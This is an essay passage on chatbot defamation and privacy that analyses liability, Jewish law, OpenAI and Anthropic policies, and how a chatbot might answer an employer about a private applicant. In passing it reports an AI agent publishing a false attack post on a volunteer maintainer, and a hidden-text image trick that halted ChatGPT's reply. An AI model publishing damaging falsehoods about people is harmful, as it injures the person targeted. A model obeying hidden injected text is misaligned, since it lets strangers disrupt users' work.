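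The operator is a much better candidate for responsibility. He set up the agent, gave it accounts of its own and let it publish without review. As Shambaugh points out, he also left it running for six days after the post appeared and didn't explain why. Defamation law counts a negligent communication as a publication, so he wouldn't necessarily avoid liability by proving that he never read the text. Whether he ordered the attack matters, contrary to Shambaugh's view, because a person who orders a false attack is more to blame than one who supervises an agent badly. The difference could also decide whether a plaintiff can prove actual malice.

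Shambaugh calls the post defamatory, but parts of it would be hard to sue over. Its accusation of "gatekeeping" is largely a judgement about a decision that readers could look up. Unlike Marta Lind, he has a visible role in a public software project, but he was a volunteer doing routine work and hadn't sought any public dispute with an AI agent or its owner.

### People who publish AI text

The attack soon led to another false publication. The technology news site Ars Technica covered the story and attributed several quotations to Shambaugh that he had never written. He suspected that the reporter had used a chatbot that made up plausible quotations when it couldn't open his blog, which blocks AI programs. The site admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations and removed the article. According to Shambaugh, the site's senior AI reporter had used the tool.

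The user-as-adopter view fits this case best. A chatbot may have composed the quotations, but a journalist presented them to the public as fact, and readers trusted them because they appeared on a news site. Under section 578, someone who publishes a defamatory AI-generated claim is treated as if they had written it. The company behind the chatbot could also be liable if it should have expected the repetition, but the journalist would still be responsible.

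Haynes Boone uses a similar hypothetical, in which a football player sues a writer, a newspaper and an AI platform over false statements in an article. The newspaper might try to claim Section 230 protection for chatbot-written text on its website. That would be hard to argue if its own writer had requested the text, edited it and published it as reporting.

A University of Tennessee coach's defamation case may test part of this. *When AI defames, is a human to blame?* (Satterfield, 2026) describes it as a test of AI-generated content. A coach at a large university may count as a public figure, as the University of Georgia's athletic director did in *Curtis Publishing v. Butts* (1967), and would then have to prove actual malice.

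A private plaintiff should find it easier to prove negligence against a person who publishes AI text than Walters did against OpenAI. Jurors can understand without expert testimony that a reporter should check a quotation against the blog post it supposedly came from.

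## What a chatbot should say when asked about a private person

Marta Lind has an interest in not losing a job over an unchecked claim, and the employer has one in not putting a thief in charge of the accounts. A chatbot that refused every question about private people would protect Lind from all six answers but fail a tenant who wants to know whether a landlord keeps people's deposits. If it instead passed on whatever it found, it would help the tenant but ruin some innocent landlords.

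### Warnings among women

The best argument for letting a chatbot repeat some unproven claims comes from the informal networks in which women warn one another about particular men. A woman who is about to meet a man alone risks serious injury, while he loses only a date if a warning about him is false. If he has hurt people who never went to the police, she won't find that in official records, and a friend of a friend may be the only person who can warn her.

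Suppose the warning has a probability p of being true. Passing it on does more good than harm if

p × H > (1 − p) × S

where H is the harm that the hearer avoids if the warning is true, and S is the harm to the subject if it is false. At p = 10%, H has to be more than nine times S. Avoiding an assault at the price of a cancelled date plausibly meets that test. The employer's case probably doesn't, because an innocent bookkeeper loses her livelihood, while a guilty one takes money that an audit might catch. Nobody can measure these harms precisely, and the formula ignores the harm that true claims do, which is a mistake for Lind's past treatment for alcohol dependence. But it explains why the same weak evidence can justify a warning about a date and not one about a bookkeeper.

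The harm to the subject also grows with the audience. In October 2017, the American writer Moira Donegan set up an anonymous online spreadsheet where women could list men in the media whom they accused of sexual misconduct. It included a note to take the entries with a grain of salt. The list spread so quickly that she took it down after about 12 hours. One of the men later sued her for defamation, and they settled in 2023.

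A chatbot would be poorly suited to passing on the warnings that women share privately about men. A woman who hears about a man from a friend can ask who was hurt and how the friend knows, and the friend has chosen to trust her. A chatbot that found the same warning online could repeat it to anyone, including the man, who might then work out who accused him. These warnings are valuable enough that women should be free to exchange them, but their value is a weaker reason for chatbots to repeat them.

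### Damaging speech in Jewish law

Jewish law forbids *lashon hara*, literally "evil tongue", which includes disparaging someone even if what is said is true, but it makes an exception for speech with a constructive purpose. YUTorah's *When is Lashon Hara Required?* traces the exception to Leviticus 19:16, which forbids people to stand idly by a neighbour's blood. Rabbis read the verse as covering any kind of harm, not only danger to life.

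Rabbi Israel Meir Kagan (d. 1933), usually called the Chafetz Chaim after his book on the subject, set out the best-known conditions for the exception. The table lists his seven conditions, as given in Yeshivat Har Etzion's *When Is It Permitted to Share Negative Information?*, and applies each to a chatbot.

| Kagan's condition | Could a chatbot meet it? |
|---|---|
| The speaker saw the event or has verified the report. | Sometimes. It can find a court record, but not what happened to a cash box. |
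| The speaker has considered whether the act was really wrong. | Partly. It can point out that courts order repayments for innocent reasons. |
| The speaker has first raised the matter with the person privately. | No, though the employer could. |
| The account is accurate and not exaggerated. | Often, if a program compares each claim with its source and keeps the date. |
| The speaker wants to protect someone, not to hurt the subject. | The condition hardly applies. A chatbot has no grudge, but its user may. |
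| Nothing else would achieve the purpose. | Seldom. The employer can usually ask Lind or phone a referee. |
| The subject will suffer no more than Jewish law warrants. | No. It has no control over what the employer does next. |

Kagan also puts a duty on the person who asks. According to the Chofetz Chaim Heritage Foundation's *Constructive Purpose*, the asker has to explain why he needs the information, because otherwise he leads the speaker into sin.

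Answer D, "Forum posts allege she took money", seems to fit one version of the first condition. *The Seven Rules of Toeles*, from the Chofetz Chaim Heritage Foundation, permits a speaker to use second-hand information if he makes clear that it is hearsay. But Kagan adds that the speaker must be sure the hearer will take precautions without believing the story. A chatbot's developer could hardly be sure of that, since the word "allegedly" barely softened people's judgements in the experiment by Baum and colleagues.

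Other rabbis think Kagan is too strict about unverified warnings. They point to Gedalya, a governor in the Bible who ignored a rumour of a plot to assassinate him. The Talmud holds him responsible for the deaths of his men. If he should have acted on an unverified rumour to protect others, it seems odd to forbid people from passing one on for the same purpose. Rabbi Shlomo Zalman Kook went further and argued that anyone who can save another person from a financial loss must warn that person, just as he must return lost property.

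Kagan answered that a possible victim's safety doesn't outweigh the suspect's right not to fall under suspicion. He borrowed the Talmud's argument against killing one innocent person to save another: "Who says that your blood is redder than his?" Rabbi Shlomo Rosner objects that this argument fails when the danger to the victim is far greater than the damage done by suspicion. His objection holds for warning a woman before a date. Kagan's third condition also works badly in that case, because it would require a woman to confront the man who attacked her before she could warn a friend. Yeshivat Har Etzion concludes that the aims of the #MeToo movement probably fall outside Kagan's exception.

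A workable rule for chatbots can keep most of Kagan's conditions and adopt Rosner's correction. Under this rule, a chatbot should report a damaging claim about a private person, even a true claim, only if it matters to a decision the user faces, an identifiable source supports it, something besides the name connects it to that person, and no gentler way of finding out would work as well. A danger to someone's life or physical safety can justify acting on weaker evidence.

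### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI (2025) told the models not to answer requests for "private or sensitive information about people", even when the information is online. Neither users nor business customers could override this. What counted as private depended partly on context, so a model could give out a mayor's office phone number but not her personal one. The company also wanted models to cite sources for personal data where possible, and it hoped to reduce errors such as inaccurate, damaging information about a person.

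These rules would stop answer B, because treatment for alcohol dependence is plainly sensitive. It is less clear whether they would stop answer D, since an accusation on an open forum isn't private in the way a phone number is. Another rule, which comes closer to addressing gossip, told models not to be gratuitously negative about individuals. In its example, a user hates a colleague for typing slowly. OpenAI wanted the model to sympathize with the user and rejected a reply that mocked the colleague. Users could switch this rule off by asking.

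The 2025 version also let models summarise or reformat sensitive text that the user supplies, such as an alumni directory with phone numbers. OpenAI reasoned that the user already has the material, so processing it adds little risk. That is sensible for a directory, but if an employer pastes in the forum posts about Lind and asks for a summary, the summary could look more authoritative than the posts.

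OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found that OpenAI now puts more emphasis on preventing the exposure of private information when it explains the purpose of its highest-ranking rules.

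The new version also calls for "contextual integrity", the idea that information suited to one setting may be out of place in another. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German trade site, gives OpenAI's example of a user who once told the model that she was pregnant. A message it later drafts to her colleagues must not reveal the pregnancy. The example protects the user, but the same reasoning supports leaving out answer B, because Lind might tell a friend about her treatment without wanting an employer to know.

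Anthropic's approach relies more on judgement. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026). The constitution lists privacy among the values Claude should weigh. It also suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a message and choose the reply that would be best overall. For a question about Marta Lind, those people would include careful employers, a jealous former partner and Lind herself. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models and notes that some specialised models don't fully fit it.

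Published rules don't show how a chatbot behaves. OpenAI writes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. The company says in *Privacy designed with intelligence* that it trains them to reject requests for private information, even if that information is online. Yet in a test by Chen and colleagues, no model refused a request once it could search the web. This doesn't prove that the models broke any rule, because the participants were academics with public careers. The Swiss developers of Apertus tested false accusations more directly, but on their own model.

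OpenAI's examples are also little help with difficult cases. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones have obvious answers. A more informative test would use invented people with invented web pages and vary who seems to be asking. Some pages would contain an anonymous accusation, and others would report the conviction of someone else with the same name.

### Refusals, citations and hedges

A refusal can reveal information about a person. Suppose 10% of job applicants have damaging material online, and a chatbot refuses 80% of questions about them and 5% of questions about everyone else. Out of 1,000 applicants, it refuses to discuss 80 of the first group and 45 of the second. An employer who gets a refusal can infer a 64% chance that the applicant has something damaging online. To avoid this, the chatbot would have to refuse for every private applicant or leave out the sensitive fact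 without saying that it had left anything out. It should not say "I can't discuss her medical history", because that suggests there is something to discuss.

A chatbot that answered only from cited pages, with a program to check them, would not give answer A but could still give D or E. Citations can also make privacy worse. *Data Privacy and Foundation Models* (King and Saade, 2026) describes a chatbot that reveals deeply personal information from posts someone wrote under a pseudonym. If Lind had discussed her recovery on a support forum under another name, a well-sourced answer could expose her more thoroughly than a rumour would.

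Marking a claim as uncertain is the weakest protection for the person it describes, judging by how people responded to "allegedly". Uncertainty about a damaging claim is more useful for deciding whether to include it at all. The drawback is that users can't judge evidence the chatbot leaves out.

Asking for the user's purpose would satisfy Kagan, but a stalker can type "I'm thinking of hiring her." A neighbour who knows the stalker might recognise the lie, but a chatbot has little information to judge it by. In its 2025 section on illicit behaviour, OpenAI told models never to ask about a user's intent to decide whether to refuse. It did allow them to ask so that they could suggest an alternative. In the example about the mayor, the model declines to give her personal number, then offers to suggest official channels if the user explains why he wants to reach her. Similarly, a chatbot could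 direct an employer to a regulated screening firm.

Correcting claims on request, which European law already requires, helps Lind only with later employers.

### Blocked names

In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error whenever it was about to output the name David Mayer, as it did with Brian Hood's. OpenAI restored Mayer's name within days and explained that one of its tools had flagged it by mistake.

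While the block on the name "David Mayer" lasted, a teacher with a pupil of that name could not have used ChatGPT to sort the class list. An employer who used it to summarise applications might have received nothing about an applicant called David Mayer, and might not have known why. The block also let strangers interfere with other people's use of ChatGPT. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer, showed that a faint "David Mayer" hidden in a picture could stop ChatGPT's reply about it.

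OpenAI now has less need for a tool as crude as blocking names. Web search, for instance, ended ChatGPT's false claim about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, according to noyb. The privacy rule in the 2025 Model Spec also distinguishes between kinds of information rather than between names. A name block might still be defensible for a few days after someone reports a serious false accusation, while the company fixes the cause.

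### Replies to the employer

A chatbot can't reliably tell which of its answers are false, so it can't simply leave those out. Its developer has to rely on what a program can check, such as whether an official record supports the claim, whether a second detail matches, how old the fact is and whether it concerns someone's health. These checks lead to the following replies when the employer asks whether Lind is honest with money.

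| Answer | Recommended reply |
|---|---|
| A. Invented embezzlement conviction | "I found no reliable information about how she handles money. This is not a criminal record check. You could ask her former employer or, with her permission, order a background check." |
| B. Past treatment for alcohol dependence | The same reply, with no mention of her health |
| C. "Colleagues find her evasive." | The same reply |
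| D. "Forum posts allege she took money." | The same reply, unless the employer asks about the posts |
| E. A namesake's conviction | The same reply, unless a second detail connects the conviction to her |
| F. Recent court order to repay funds | The date, the amount, the reason for the order and a link, with a suggestion to ask her about it |

The reply to A could reassure the employer too much, since "no reliable information" may sound like a clean record, so it includes a note that a search is not a criminal record check. The same wording is riskier for E, because if the conviction did belong to this Marta Lind, the employer might hire an embezzler the chatbot could have exposed. But a background check using her date of birth could settle the question, and an employer who skips it has chosen to take that risk.

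An employer could complain that the reply to B hides a true fact and lets a software company decide what is relevant to a job. The complaint is serious for jobs in which a relapse could kill someone, such as flying a plane. But employers in those fields usually have medical checks that applicants know about, and an old web page doesn't show how Lind is doing now.

The employer might defend C by pointing out that referees give vague impressions all the time, and these are often useful. But a referee can explain what Lind was evasive about. The employer would learn nothing by asking the chatbot, because its remark doesn't come from a colleague of Lind's.

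The court order in F is recent, official and relevant to a bookkeeper's work. The employer could ask Lind herself, but she might not mention it. The main worry is that the employer will stop reading at "a court ordered her to repay" and miss the reason, which may be innocent. A chatbot could reduce the damage by applying a time limit, such as the seven-year rule for US screening firms.

D is the hardest. The posts are anonymous, nobody has confirmed them, and one person may have written them all. If the employer has already seen them and asks about them, the chatbot should acknowledge them, explain these weaknesses, and say that it found nothing to support the accusation. It should do the same if the employer asks why she stole the money, since that question assumes a theft. OpenAI clarified its guidance on false or unsupported premises in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*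 (2026).

The best objection to leaving the posts out comes from the warning networks. If the posts were about a landlord who enters women's flats at night, they might be a tenant's only warning, and the potential harm would be grave enough to justify passing them on. But if chatbots made an exception for grave accusations, liars would learn which accusations to invent. For example, a rival who now writes that Lind took money would instead write that she hurt a child.

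A chatbot could avoid part of this problem by recommending a precaution without repeating the accusation. It can advise any tenant to ask about changing the lock, and anyone meeting a stranger to choose a public place and tell a friend, whatever the forums contain. This is close to Kagan's idea that a hearer should take care without believing the story. But general advice is easy to ignore, and a woman who would have cancelled the meeting after reading the posts may go.
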